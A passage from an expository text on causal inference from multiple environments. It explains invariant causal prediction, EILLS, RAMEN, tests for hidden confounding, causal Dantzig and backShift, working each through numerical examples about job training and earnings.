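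Peters and colleagues tested invariant causal prediction on simulated data, where the true causes are known, generating 1,000 datasets in each of 100 settings. Consistent with its guarantee, the method kept its error rate within the target of at most 5%, whereas every competing method included a false cause in at least 40% of its answers in some settings. But it was the best method at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, while a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise was best in 54.

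### Costs and failures

The number of subsets doubles with every covariate, so 30 covariates have more than a billion. The search can stop early if the empty set passes, or if the subsets kept so far have no covariate in common, but then the answer is empty. To establish a non-empty answer, the analyst has to go through all the subsets. To reduce their number, the analyst can limit the number of causes in advance or discard unpromising covariates first. The yeast study did both, allowing at most three causes from a shortlist of ten genes, which left 176 subsets per gene. Without the shortlist, there would have been about 39 billion. If the preliminary selection discards a true cause with probability at most α, the guarantee weakens from 1 − α to 1 − 2α.

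Low power is often a more serious problem. In the worked example, the method can report training as a cause only if the test rejects {X2}, because {X1} and {X2} share no variables. The faster test fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the residual variances in the two cities, which are 0.70 and 0.85. At the 5% level, it needs roughly 1,000 people from each city for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. With 200 from each, it would usually keep {X2}, and the reported set would be empty. Comparing the two slopes directly would need only about 100 people per city.

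An empty answer can arise in two ways. If the empty set passes, or the subsets that pass have no variable in common, the environments may be too similar or the samples too small, and more data could help. If every subset fails, the model is probably wrong, for example because the outcome's mechanism differs between environments. In that case, one can look for invariance among only the unaffected environments, but this multiplies the number of tests. If two of ten environments may be affected, there are 45 possible pairs to leave out.

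Hidden confounding can also make every subset fail. In the original training example, where motivation is unmeasured, neither the empty set nor {T} passes, so the method returns nothing.

Hidden confounding can also make the method report a false direct cause. Suppose a subsidy affects hours of training, hours affect earnings, and unmeasured motivation affects both hours and earnings. The cities differ only in the subsidies they pay. Earnings have the same distribution in both cities given the subsidy, or given the subsidy and hours together. Given hours alone, the distributions differ, because someone who trains a lot without a subsidy is probably more motivated than someone who trains as much with one. The subsets that pass are therefore {subsidy} and {subsidy, hours}. The subsidy is the only variable in both, so the method reports it as a direct cause and omits hours, the only measured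 direct cause.

The error is limited because the subsidy does raise earnings through training. Peters and colleagues prove that, under faithfulness, the reported set contains only direct or indirect causes of the outcome, even when there are hidden variables. An analyst can still use the answer to learn whether a variable has any effect, but may be misled about how the effect comes about.

Peters and colleagues also describe a version for hidden confounding. It allows the error to depend on the covariates and requires only that the distribution of Y − γT be the same in every environment for some coefficient γ. In the original training example, the variance of Y − γT is 11 − 8γ + 2γ² in the first city and 13 − 12γ + 4γ² in the second. The difference is 2(γ − 1)², which is zero only at γ = 1, the true effect. Like other methods for hidden confounding, this one assumes that the environments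 do not change the confounder itself. Ordinary regression no longer gives the coefficients, so the analyst has to try a grid of values, whose size grows exponentially with the number of covariates. Causal Dantzig avoids the grid by restricting how environments may differ.

### Choosing the best-predicting invariant set

Intersecting all the invariant subsets is a cautious rule. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, propose an estimator, known as EILLS, that selects a single set instead. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise

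Σ_e E_e[(Y − βᵀX)²] + γ Σ_{j: β_j ≠ 0} Σ_e ( E_e[(Y − βᵀX) X_j] )²,

where e runs over the environments. The first part is the ordinary squared prediction error. The second is a penalty, with weight γ, on every selected covariate that is correlated with the residual in some environment. It is zero exactly when β is the best linear prediction from the selected covariates in every environment at once. With a large enough γ, EILLS therefore selects the best-predicting set whose coefficients are invariant.

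This changes which mistakes are likely. In the example with training, earnings and savings, the two methods give these answers with unlimited data:

| What differs in the second city | Invariant causal prediction | EILLS |
|---|---|---|
| Hours vary more: Var(X1) = 4 | training | training and savings, each with coefficient 1/2 |
| Savings are noisier: Var(e_2) = 3 | nothing | training, with coefficient 1 |
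| Both | training | training, with coefficient 1 |

EILLS tends to include effects that the environments do not change. In the first row, it includes savings because they improve the prediction and nothing about them differs between the cities. Invariant causal prediction tends to omit causes that the environments do not change. In the second row, the distribution of earnings is the same in both cities, so the empty set passes and invariant causal prediction returns no causes. EILLS gives the right answer there because the empty set predicts badly.

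Some covariates may be correlated with the outcome's error on average over the environments. EILLS identifies the causal coefficients if, for every set of covariates that includes one of these, the regression coefficients differ between at least two environments. The first row violates this condition. When the condition holds, two environments can be enough, and Fan and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks as fast as in ordinary linear regression. But an analyst cannot check the condition directly, because the outcome's error depends on the causes the analyst is trying to find. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) criticises such conditions as abstract.

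EILLS also tests a weaker form of invariance than Peters and colleagues do, because it compares coefficients and ignores the size of the residuals. Let Var(X1) again be 1 in the first city and 4 in the second, and let Var(e_2) be 0.5 and 1.25. The slope of earnings on savings is then 0.8 in both cities. The residual variances are 0.4 and 1 when savings is the predictor, for a total of 1.4, and 1 in each city when training is, for a total of 2. EILLS would therefore choose savings and reject training, the true cause. Invariant causal prediction would reject savings because its residual variances differ between the cities. The slopes in this example match exactly only because of the variances chosen, but with limited data an approximate match can lead to the same error.

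*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) introduces FAIR, an estimator related to EILLS. EILLS is linear, while FAIR also handles nonlinear relationships, including those that neural networks represent. One function predicts the outcome from the selected covariates, and a second tries to predict the residuals in each environment from the same covariates. Training penalises the first function when the second can predict its residuals. FAIR requires discrete environment labels, and it selects among measured variables, so it can't construct new features from raw data such as text.

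### Computational limits

EILLS and FAIR are less conservative than invariant causal prediction, but they still involve a search over subsets of covariates. The EILLS penalty depends on which coefficients are non-zero, so finding the true minimum takes time that grows exponentially with the number of covariates. FAIR can use gradient-based training, which works well in practice but isn't guaranteed to find the minimum.

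It was long unclear whether a cleverer algorithm could do better. Gu, Fang and colleagues prove in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) that in general it cannot, unless most computer scientists are wrong to believe that P ≠ NP. They show that even with the exact covariances in only two environments, it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of covariates has regression coefficients that are the same in both and not all zero. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, would also give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If P ≠ NP, no such algorithm exists.

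The proof translates logic puzzles into regression problems. In a 3SAT puzzle, each clause is a requirement that at least one of three statements be true, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the question is whether all the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Seven assignments of true and false to a clause's variables satisfy it, and each gets its own covariate. With one extra covariate, a puzzle of k clauses becomes a regression with 7k + 1 covariates. In the first environment, all the covariates are uncorrelated and every coefficient is 1. In the second, covariates for contradictory assignments are correlated, which changes their coefficients. A set of covariates is invariant only if it contains the extra covariate and one assignment for every clause, with no contradictions, so finding an invariant set is the same as solving the puzzle.

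The problem assumes exact covariances, so more data would not make it easier. Gu and colleagues show that it remains hard even when there is at most one non-trivial invariant set and the identification condition for EILLS holds, so the difficulty does not come from having many invariant sets. It also remains hard for the stricter invariance of Peters and colleagues, and when each covariate is correlated with only a few others.

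Invariant prediction is also hard to approximate. Gu and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a relative error below d^(−ε), where d is the number of covariates and ε is any fixed positive number. In ordinary regression with many irrelevant covariates, finding the best small subset is also hard, but the lasso, a fast method that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, still predicts reasonably well.

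These results are for worst cases that encode logic puzzles, so data from hospitals or labour markets may be easier to analyse, and an exhaustive search is easy anyway with 13 covariates. But a fast method with a general guarantee must assume something beyond invariance and sufficient differences between environments.

Gu and colleagues propose a method that makes such an assumption explicit. It adds a lasso penalty to the regression on pooled data, with a separate weight for each covariate. For every set of at most k covariates that includes the one in question, the method measures how much the best predictions differ between environments. The weight is the smallest of these differences, so a covariate that belongs to an invariant set of at most k covariates has weight zero and is not penalized. If every direct cause belongs to such a set and the identification condition for EILLS holds,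 the method recovers the causal coefficients when the penalty is strong enough. With 100 covariates and k = 2, it has to check 5,050 sets instead of about 10³⁰. The assumption that every direct cause belongs to such a set holds for k = 1 if the direct causes are uncorrelated with one another in every environment, but it can fail when several causes are closely related.

A weaker penalty gives a compromise between the causal coefficients and those that predict best in the pooled data. Gu and colleagues tested this on daily returns of 100 large American companies, predicting two property stocks from the other stocks' returns that day and all 100 returns the day before. They used two 100-day periods as environments, a later period to set the strength of the penalty, and four more 100-day periods as tests. In the worst test period, the method explained 13% of the variance for one stock and 5%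 for the other, on average over 100 repetitions. For both stocks, Causal Dantzig and two related methods did worse than always predicting the average return, and a method for time series did so for one of them. Since Gu and colleagues chose the penalty to minimise prediction error, the result is evidence of stable prediction, but the selected stocks need not be causes of the returns.

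## Choosing what to adjust for and testing for hidden confounding

Many studies start with a known treatment, so the analyst only has to decide which covariates to adjust for. Analysts often adjust for every recorded covariate, but this can create bias where there was none.

### When adjusting for everything goes wrong

Suppose researchers study whether smoking in pregnancy raises infant mortality, and that in truth it has no effect. The study covers 10,000 babies of smokers and 10,000 of non-smokers. In each group, 1,000 babies have a birth defect that nobody recorded. The death rate is 10% among babies with the defect and 1% among the others. The defect always causes low birth weight. Among babies without the defect, 4,000 of the smokers' babies and 1,000 of the non-smokers' babies also have low birth weight.

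| Birth weight | Non-smokers' babies | Deaths | Smokers' babies | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,000 | 110 (5.5%) | 5,000 | 140 (2.8%) |
| Normal | 8,000 | 80 (1%) | 5,000 | 50 (1%) |
| All | 10,000 | 190 (1.9%) | 10,000 | 190 (1.9%) |

The comparison of death risk between smokers' and non-smokers' babies is correct without adjustment. Adjusting for birth weight gives a risk of 1.6% with smoking and 2.6% without, so smoking wrongly appears to save lives. This happens because smoking may be why a smoker's baby is small, whereas a non-smoker's small baby is more likely to have a birth defect.

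A bad control is a covariate that biases the estimate when an analyst adjusts for it. De Bartolomeis, Kostin and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly robust identification of treatment effects from multiple environments*, give birth weight as a prominent example. They also cite Acharya and colleagues (2016), who estimated that as many as two in three empirical political science papers with causal conclusions adjust for a bad control.

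Adjusting only for variables that precede the treatment would avoid this mistake, but not every mistake. Suppose free time F affects both hours of training T and the number of professional events X that a person attended before the programme. Social connections C affect both X and later earnings Y:

T = F + e_t
X = F + C
Y = T + C + e_y

F, C and the noise terms are independent with variance 1, and nobody measured F or C. No variable influences both training and earnings, so a regression of Y on T gives the true effect, 1. Adding X to the regression lowers the coefficient on T to 2/3. Among people who attended the same number of events, those with more free time have fewer connections, so people who train more tend to have fewer connections, which lowers their earnings. Statisticians call this M-bias.

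If the data are Gaussian, a model in which X is an ordinary confounder fits them equally well, and in that model the analyst should adjust for X. The analyst therefore can't tell from a single source whether to adjust for X.

### How RAMEN selects covariates

RAMEN, a method by De Bartolomeis and colleagues, uses differences between environments to choose which variables to adjust for. It relies on two facts about causal models. Adjusting for all the direct causes of the treatment removes confounding, because the remaining variation in treatment is due to chance. Adjusting for all the other direct causes of the outcome also removes it, because whatever else influenced the treatment can then affect the outcome only through the treatment.

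The analyst doesn't know which covariates are direct causes, so RAMEN looks for invariance, much as invariant causal prediction does. For a yes-or-no treatment T and a subset S of the covariates, it checks two conditions:

- The probability of treatment given S is the same in every environment.
- The average outcome given S is the same in every environment, among the treated and also among the untreated.

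Either condition is enough. Suppose two hospitals follow the same guideline, giving a drug to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild cases. Half the patients in one hospital are severe cases, compared with a fifth in the other, so the hospitals treat 50% and 32% of their patients. The treatment probabilities are the same given severity, so severity passes the treatment condition. If the quality of nursing also differs between the hospitals and isn't recorded, no subset passes the outcome condition, but adjusting for severity is still correct.

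To measure how far a subset is from passing, RAMEN computes a loss. For the treatment condition it is

J_S(T) = max_e max_h ( E_e[ (T − π(X_S)) h(X_S) ] )²,

where π(X_S) is the treatment probability in the pooled data, and h ranges over all functions with values between −1 and 1. If the pooled probability is too low for some group of patients in one environment, a function h that picks out that group makes the loss positive. The loss is zero only if the pooled probability is right for everyone everywhere. The outcome loss J_S(Y) has the same form, with the treated and untreated handled separately. RAMEN chooses the subset for which the smaller of the two losses is lowest.

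It then estimates the average effect in environment e as

E_e[ μ₁ − μ₀ + T(Y − μ₁)/π − (1 − T)(Y − μ₀)/(1 − π) ],

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average outcomes of treated and untreated people with the same values of the chosen covariates. This formula gives the right answer whichever condition the subset passed. If it passed the outcome condition, μ₁ − μ₀ is the effect among people with those values and the other terms average zero. If it passed the treatment condition, dividing by π and 1 − π reweights the sample so that it resembles a randomised trial, and any errors in μ₁ and μ₀ cancel.

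"Doubly robust" usually describes an estimator that is correct if either the treatment model or the outcome model is correct. De Bartolomeis and colleagues use the term to mean robustness to unmeasured variables. Their approach works if, for either the treatment or the outcome, the analyst has measured all of its direct causes and its average given those causes is the same in every environment. The analyst doesn't need to know which of the two meets these conditions.

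RAMEN can therefore tolerate some hidden confounders. If family wealth affects enrolment only through schooling, and the data include schooling, wealth doesn't have to be measured. But if a hidden variable directly causes both treatment and outcome, both sets of direct causes are incomplete and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Other conditions and the earlier method

The guarantee also requires overlap given the chosen covariates, and environments that differ enough that any subset that passes predicts the treatment or outcome exactly as well as that variable's true direct causes do. To see how strong this second condition is, suppose that in the earlier example with training, earnings and savings, training is a yes-or-no choice and the cities differ only in how many people enrol. Average earnings given enrolment are then the same in every city, whether or not the analyst also conditions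 on savings. The subsets with and without savings therefore both have zero loss, and if RAMEN returns savings, the estimate is half the true effect.

RAMEN also assumes that there are no mediators, which are variables through which the treatment affects the outcome. For example, training may affect earnings through skill. In the ICLR version, De Bartolomeis and colleagues stated that with mediators the method still identifies the natural direct effect, the part of the effect that bypasses the mediator. In a later revision, they say only that interpreting the result requires additional assumptions. The more cautious statement seems right, because the meaning of the estimate depends on which subset of variables the method selects. A mediator can be among the direct causes of the outcome but never among those of the treatment.

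In 2021, Claudia Shi, Victor Veitch and David Blei proposed using several environments to avoid bad controls. De Bartolomeis and colleagues describe this method as looking for invariance only in the outcome and assuming that the data include every variable in the causal graph. It can fail when an unmeasured cause of the outcome differs between environments, as nursing quality does in the hospital example. It also relies on invariant risk minimisation, a technique for learning features whose relation to the outcome is stable. Even in linear problems, the number of environments this technique needs grows in proportion to the number of covariates.

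### How well RAMEN works

De Bartolomeis and colleagues first simulated five environments with 2,500 records each, five covariates and a true treatment effect of 1. Depending on the simulation, one covariate was an effect of the outcome, an effect of both treatment and outcome, or pure noise. RAMEN had a lower average error than Shi and colleagues' method, adjusting for all covariates, or adjusting for none. When only the treatment was invariant and that covariate was an effect of the outcome, Shi and colleagues' method did worse than adjusting for all covariates.

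De Bartolomeis and colleagues also ran a simulation on 100 random causal graphs of 20 variables, with 2,000 records per environment. Checking every subset of covariates was too slow, so they used a faster version that gives each covariate a probability of inclusion and tunes these probabilities by gradient descent. This version had the lowest error for every number of environments they tried, although it isn't guaranteed to find the best subset.

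The simulations also show what happens when the assumptions fail. In one set, De Bartolomeis and colleagues took six covariates from records of 748 premature infants and simulated the treatment and outcome. When neither treatment nor outcome was invariant, RAMEN often selected no covariates and did about as badly as no adjustment. When only the outcome was invariant and there was a mediator, RAMEN usually selected the mediator and its error rose sharply. Adjusting for everything was best when the extra covariate was pure noise, as expected, because there was no bad control to avoid.

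For a test on real data, De Bartolomeis and colleagues estimated the effect of smoking in pregnancy on birth weight. They used records of 4,642 patients with 20 covariates, and divided the records into four environments by the quarter of the year in which the baby was born.

| Method | Estimated effect on birth weight (grams) | Standard deviation over 100 random starts |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −275 | below 0.1 |
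| Adjusting for all 20 covariates | −158 | below 0.1 |
| Shi and colleagues | −183 | 48 |
| RAMEN, faster version | −215 | 25 |

Only RAMEN's average falls within the range of 200 to 250 grams that De Bartolomeis and colleagues take from earlier research. Three problems weaken this support. The benchmark is not fully independent, because one of the analyses behind it comes from the same work as the dataset. The standard deviations measure only variation from the algorithm's random start and leave out sampling error. It is also unclear whether birth quarters differ enough to satisfy the condition on environments.

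### What two people from the same city reveal

Data from several environments may reveal that a hidden variable directly causes both treatment and outcome. Karlsson and Krijthe derive a test for this from the principle of independent mechanisms.

Take many cities, each with its own average motivation m, timetable s and pay level p, which vary independently of one another. For each resident,

U = m + e_u
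T = U + s + e_t
Y = T + 2U + p + e_y,

where U is motivation, T hours of training and Y earnings, and each noise term has variance 1. Within each city this is the original training example, in which the true effect is 1 but a regression gives 2.

Suppose we predict the earnings of a city resident, i, from i's own hours. If motivation had no effect on earnings, adding the hours of another resident of the same city, j, would not improve the prediction. Given i's hours, i's earnings would depend only on the city's pay level and on noise. J's hours carry information about the city's timetable and motivation but none about its pay level, because the three vary independently.

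With hidden confounding, j's hours do help. If cities differ only in their timetables and j trained a lot, the city probably has a generous timetable, so i's long hours are weaker evidence of motivation and we should expect i to earn less. If cities differ only in average motivation, j's long hours suggest that i is motivated too, and we should expect i to earn more. A regression of i's earnings on both people's hours gives these coefficients:

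| Variance of timetables between cities | Variance of average motivation between cities | Coefficient on the other person's hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With measured confounders X, the condition that holds in the absence of hidden confounding is

Y_i is independent of T_j given T_i, X_i and X_j.

Karlsson and Krijthe checked all 40 possible causal graphs of T, Y, X and one hidden variable, assuming that X affects both treatment and outcome and that the outcome does not affect the treatment. The condition failed in exactly those graphs where the hidden variable causes both T and Y. Applying this result to data requires faithfulness, which fails in the third row of the table.

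The test uses one pair of people from each environment, so the sample size is the number of environments. Karlsson and Krijthe repeat the test with new pairs and combine the p-values, which greatly increases its power. They treat the repeated tests as independent, but all of them use the same environments. If pay and timetables happen to be correlated in the cities studied, that coincidence affects every test, and combining the results could produce a false alarm.

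In a simulation with 500 environments, 100 people in each and no confounding, the test's false-alarm rate stayed within the intended 5%. A simpler test, which checks whether the outcome has the same distribution given treatment in every environment, gave more false alarms the more the outcome's mechanism varied. Karlsson and Krijthe also simulated treatments and outcomes from the covariates of American twin births, with 51 birth states as environments. Stronger confounding bias was easier to detect, but adjusting for more covariates reduced the test's power.

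### When the test misleads

False alarms arise when mechanisms vary together. If cities with generous timetables also pay more, one person's hours help predict the earnings of another person in the same city, even without confounding. Karlsson and Krijthe found only one harmless link between mechanisms, which is between the distributions of the measured and hidden confounders. Selection can also cause false alarms if both treatment and outcome affect who enters the data and the selection rule differs between environments.

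The test can also miss confounding. It cannot detect confounding if neither the treatment's mechanism nor the hidden confounder's distribution changes between environments, as in the last row of the table. It also fails in the third row, where both change but their influences cancel. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but near-cancellation also makes confounding hard to detect. In simulations with 1,000 environments, the detection rate fell towards zero as the variances approached the values at which the influences cancel.

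### Comparing regression coefficients across environments

Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, replace the pairs with a two-stage procedure. In each environment, the analyst fits one regression of the treatment on the covariates and another of the outcome on the treatment and covariates. The analyst then tests whether the coefficients of the two regressions are related across environments.

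The training example has no covariates, so the treatment regression gives only each city's average hours, m + s. The earnings regression has a slope of 2 in every city and an intercept of p + m − s. The average hours and the intercept therefore both depend on m and s. If only timetables vary, a timetable that adds an hour for everyone raises a city's average hours by one and lowers its intercept by one. Without confounding, the intercept would be p, which is unrelated to average hours.

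The test statistic combines the covariances between all pairs of coefficients from the two regressions. To estimate how large it would be by chance, the procedure repeatedly resamples the data and shuffles the treatment coefficients among the environments. Without the resampling, the false-alarm rate can exceed the intended level because the coefficients are only estimates.

In linear simulations, this procedure detected confounding more often than the pair test for every number of environments. With few environments, a test that assumes the same outcome mechanism in every environment was even more powerful, but it falsely detected confounding when that mechanism changed. On the twin data, with up to four of five confounders hidden, this procedure had more power than either alternative.

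Its main weakness is that both regressions must have the right form. When Karlsson and Krijthe fitted straight lines to data from a quadratic model, the procedure raised too many false alarms. More flexible regressions brought the false alarm rate below 5% but reduced the power.

A rejection shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. The cause could be hidden confounding, related mechanisms or a badly specified regression. If the cause is confounding, the analyst knows not to trust the estimate of 2 but still doesn't know that the effect is 1.

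### No detection is not proof of absence

Both papers overstate what a negative result shows. In the earlier one, Karlsson and Krijthe argue that a failure to reject can only mean there are no hidden confounders, because related mechanisms cause only false positives. But the third row of the table, a case of their own worked example of a faithfulness violation, has confounding and no dependence. Related mechanisms can also hide confounding. In the first row, a covariance of 1 between timetables and pay would add 1/4 to the coefficient and bring it to zero.

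In the later paper, Karlsson and Krijthe write that an analyst who accepts the null hypothesis should consider the assumptions to hold. They support the procedure with a theorem that, in linear models with Gaussian noise, the coefficients are related if and only if there is hidden confounding, provided that the treatment's mechanism or the confounder's average varies. The theorem needs an exception for cancellation. For example, if m and s are Gaussian with equal variances, m + s and p + m − s are independent, although motivation still confounds the effect.

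Even without cancellation, a study may have too few environments to detect confounding. Suppose only timetables and pay differ between cities, with variances of 1 and 4. The correlation between average hours and the intercept is then about −0.45. With ten cities, a standard correlation test at the 5% level has roughly a 25% chance of detecting this correlation, however many people are sampled in each city. Raising that chance to 80% would require about 37 cities. Yet the confounding is large enough that the regression in every city gives twice the true effect.

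## Cancelling a hidden confounder by comparing environments

When a confounder is hidden, an analyst can sometimes cancel its influence by subtracting the covariances of one environment from those of another. In the job-training example, an hour of training has a true effect of b = 1, and unmeasured motivation U raises earnings with coefficient g = 2. Data from the first city alone fit many other effects equally well. Now suppose that training centres in a second city set more varied timetables, so that Var(e_t) is 4 instead of 1, and that nothing else differs:

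| | Var(T) | Cov(T, Y) | Regression slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| First city | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Second city | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Difference | 3 | 3 | |

Both regression slopes are wrong, but the ratio of the two differences, (7 − 4)/(5 − 2), is 1, the true effect.

Substituting the earnings equation into the covariance shows why:

Cov(T, Y) = b·Var(T) + g·Var(U).

The second term, the confounder's contribution, is 2 in both cities because the timetables are unrelated to motivation. Subtracting one city's covariance from the other's therefore removes this term and leaves b times the difference in Var(T). A regression within one city divides the whole covariance by Var(T), so the confounder's term adds 2/2 = 1 to the slope in the first city and 2/5 = 0.4 in the second.

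Suppose instead that the timetables are alike and motivation varies more in the second city, with Var(U) equal to 4. Var(T) is again 5, but Cov(T, Y) is 13, and the same formula gives (13 − 4)/(5 − 2) = 3. The confounder's contribution to the covariance has risen from 2 to 8, and the formula wrongly includes the extra 6 in the effect of training.

In general, the formula gives b + g·s, where s is the share of the increase in Var(T) that comes from motivation. If that share were a tenth, the formula would give 1.2. A regression within one city has a bias of the same form, but there s is motivation's share of Var(T) itself, which is one half in the first city. Comparing cities therefore helps when motivation accounts for a smaller share of the difference in Var(T) between cities than of Var(T) within a city.

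But s can also be negative or greater than 1. If Var(U) fell from 1 to 0.8 while Var(e_t) rose from 1 to 1.3, Var(T) would rise by only 0.1 and Cov(T, Y) would fall by 0.3, giving an estimate of −3. When the treatment's variance hardly differs between environments, a small change in the confounder's variance can make the estimate far worse than the regression's.

Small differences also require a lot of data. With Gaussian variables and 100 people from each city, the estimate in the first table has a standard error of about 0.22. If Var(e_t) had risen only to 1.1, the same precision would take about 60,000 people from each city.

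### Causal Dantzig

Causal Dantzig, the method of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, extends this subtraction to any number of covariates. Let X be the row of covariates and β the column of their direct effects on Y. With several covariates, inner-product invariance means that, for each X_k and any two environments,

E₁[X_k(Y − Xβ)] = E₂[X_k(Y − Xβ)].

Here Y − Xβ is the outcome's error. Moving the terms with β to one side gives

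Gβ = Z, where G = E₁[XᵀX] − E₂[XᵀX] and Z = E₁[XᵀY] − E₂[XᵀY].

The Gram matrix E[XᵀX] holds the average product of every pair of covariates. If G is invertible, the solution is β = G⁻¹Z. Ordinary least squares has the same form, but with the Gram matrix of a single dataset instead of the difference. With one covariate of mean zero, the solution reduces to the ratio in the training example. Because the method relies on products rather than covariances, it can also use a source that shifts a covariate's average.

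The condition holds under what Rothenhäusler and colleagues call additive interventions, in which an environment only adds terms to the covariates that are uncorrelated with the original errors. The terms added to different covariates may be correlated with one another. The original errors may also be correlated, which is how the model represents hidden confounders. Variables may affect each other in a loop.

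An environment must act on enough covariates for G to be invertible. Suppose the analyst adds savings, X2 = Y + e_2, to the list of candidate causes, and only the timetables differ between the cities. An extra 3 units of variance in hours pass through to earnings and savings, so every entry of G and Z is 3 and the two equations are identical:

3β₁ + 3β₂ = 3
3β₁ + 3β₂ = 3.

The effects of training and savings could be any pair that adds up to 1, such as 1 for training and 0 for savings. If savings are also noisier in the second city, with Var(e_2) higher by 2, the second equation becomes 3β₁ + 5β₂ = 3. The only solution is then β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0, which is correct. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose one environment has no interventions, and no addition to a covariate duplicates the additions to others. Then the effects are identifiable exactly when every covariate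 receives an addition in at least one environment. They acknowledge that this is a strong requirement when there are many covariates.

When it fails, the solutions are still useful for prediction. Every solution has residuals with the same distribution in all the environments, and in any new environment that adds something only to covariates that earlier environments had already shifted. In the savings example, an analyst could predict earnings from savings alone with equal accuracy under any future timetable, even though savings don't cause earnings.

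Random errors in measuring hours cancel for the same reason that the confounder does. Suppose these errors add 1 to the variance of recorded hours in both cities. The regression slopes fall to 4/3 and 7/6, but the ratio is still (7 − 4)/(6 − 3) = 1. If the error variance were 2 in the second city and still 1 in the first, the ratio would be (7 − 4)/(7 − 3) = 3/4.

Causal Dantzig also depends on linearity, perhaps more than an ordinary regression does. Suppose the earnings equation is Y = T − 0.01T³ + 2U + e_y, so that an extra hour has the largest effect near the average number of hours. With Gaussian variables, the average effect of an hour is 0.94 in the first city and 0.85 in the second. The confounder cancels, but the ratio of differences is 0.79, which is below the average effect in either city.

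With more covariates than records, G has no inverse in the sample. Rothenhäusler and colleagues then choose the β with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients among all those for which Gβ is close to Z. This step comes from the Dantzig selector, a regression method for many covariates that gives causal Dantzig its name. Linear programming can solve the problem without a search through subsets of covariates. However, the method tends to drop covariates that no environment has affected, and these may include true causes.

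In simulations with two covariates, hidden confounders and 1,000 records, causal Dantzig's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 96% of the time. The intervals from invariant causal prediction, which assumes no hidden confounding, contained it only 30% of the time in the runs where the method did not reject every model. With 50 records, causal Dantzig's intervals still had about the right coverage, but their average length was 66 for a coefficient whose true value was 0.

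Rothenhäusler and colleagues also tested an early version of the method on the yeast data from the study of invariant causal prediction. They withheld a fifth of the gene deletions at a time and predicted their effects from the rest. The four predictions that the method selected most often all matched strong effects in the withheld data. This is a small number, and the lasso had first narrowed the list of candidate causes for each gene, but here the predictions could be checked against experiments.

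### Letting the outcome's noise change too

Economists had used changing variances for a different problem, in which two variables affect each other and there is no clear treatment or outcome. Rigobon (2003), in *Identification Through Heteroskedasticity*, measured how the returns on Argentinean, Brazilian and Mexican government bonds affect one another at the same moment. Heteroskedasticity means that the variance of a shock is not constant. For two countries, such a model reads

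M = aA + e_M
A = cM + e_A,

where M and A are the Mexican and Argentinean returns and the shocks e_M and e_A are uncorrelated. One period of data provides three numbers, Var(M), Var(A) and Cov(M, A), for four unknowns, a, c and the variances of the two shocks. A second period in which the shocks have different variances provides three more numbers and adds only two unknowns, because a and c stay the same. That makes six equations for six unknowns, and Rigobon shows that the system is then just identified. The two variances must not change in the same proportion. If both doubled, all three numbers would double too, and the second period would add no information about a and c.

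The data also don't determine which shock belongs to which country. Solving each equation for the other variable gives a model with coefficients 1/c and 1/a that fits equally well. *Identifying Shocks via Time-Varying Volatility* (Lewis, 2018) therefore describes such systems as identifiable up to the order of the shocks. An analyst can choose between the two models by assuming that a·c is below 1, so that a shock dies out as it passes back and forth. The rival model's product, 1/(a·c), is then above 1, which rules it out.

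In this approach the variance of any shock may change, including the outcome's, but the basic two-period version has no hidden confounder. A shock common to both countries is a hidden confounder. If its variance also changes freely, each new period provides three numbers but adds three unknowns, so the unknowns outnumber the known numbers however many periods there are. With three countries, each period provides six numbers and adds only four unknown variances, so by this count four periods could be enough. Rigobon discusses both common shocks and errors in dividing the data into periods.

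*backShift* (Rothenhäusler, Heinze and colleagues, 2015) allows for feedback, a hidden confounder and changes at every variable, including the outcome. Each environment may add a random shift to each variable, and the shifts' variances may differ between environments. The coefficients and the original noise, including the confounding, must stay the same, and shifts at different variables must be uncorrelated. Subtracting one environment's covariance matrix from another's then cancels the original noise and leaves only the shifts, so the right coefficients turn every such difference into a diagonal matrix.

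For the training example, let c be a possible reverse effect of earnings on hours. The method looks for values of b and c such that the change in Cov(T − cY, Y − bT) between environments is zero. Between the first two cities, Var(T), Cov(T, Y) and Var(Y) all rise by 3, so the condition is

3 − 3b − 3c + 3bc = 3(1 − b)(1 − c) = 0,

which says only that b or c is 1. Suppose that in a third city nothing differs from the first except that Var(e_y) is higher by 1. Then only Var(Y) changes, the condition becomes −c = 0, and it follows that b = 1. Three cities have revealed both the effect of training and the absence of an effect in the other direction, without any record of motivation.

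Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that backShift needs at least three environments. The changes in shift variance for any two variables must also not be in the same proportion in every comparison between environments. If the variances are drawn independently from continuous distributions, three environments are enough with probability 1. Like the bond model, backShift excludes the rival solution by limiting feedback, and it issues a warning if no solution satisfies the limit.

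| Method | What may differ between environments | What must stay the same | Fewest environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Dantzig | Additions to the covariates, which may be correlated with one another | Coefficients, confounding, and no addition to the outcome | 2 |
| Rigobon, basic version | Variance of every shock, including the outcome's | Coefficients; shocks uncorrelated, so no hidden confounder | 2 |
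| backShift | Variance of an uncorrelated shift at every variable, including the outcome | Coefficients, original noise and confounding | 3 |

All of these methods restrict how the variance of a hidden confounder of two variables can change. In backShift, a change in this variance would amount to correlated shifts at the treatment and the outcome.

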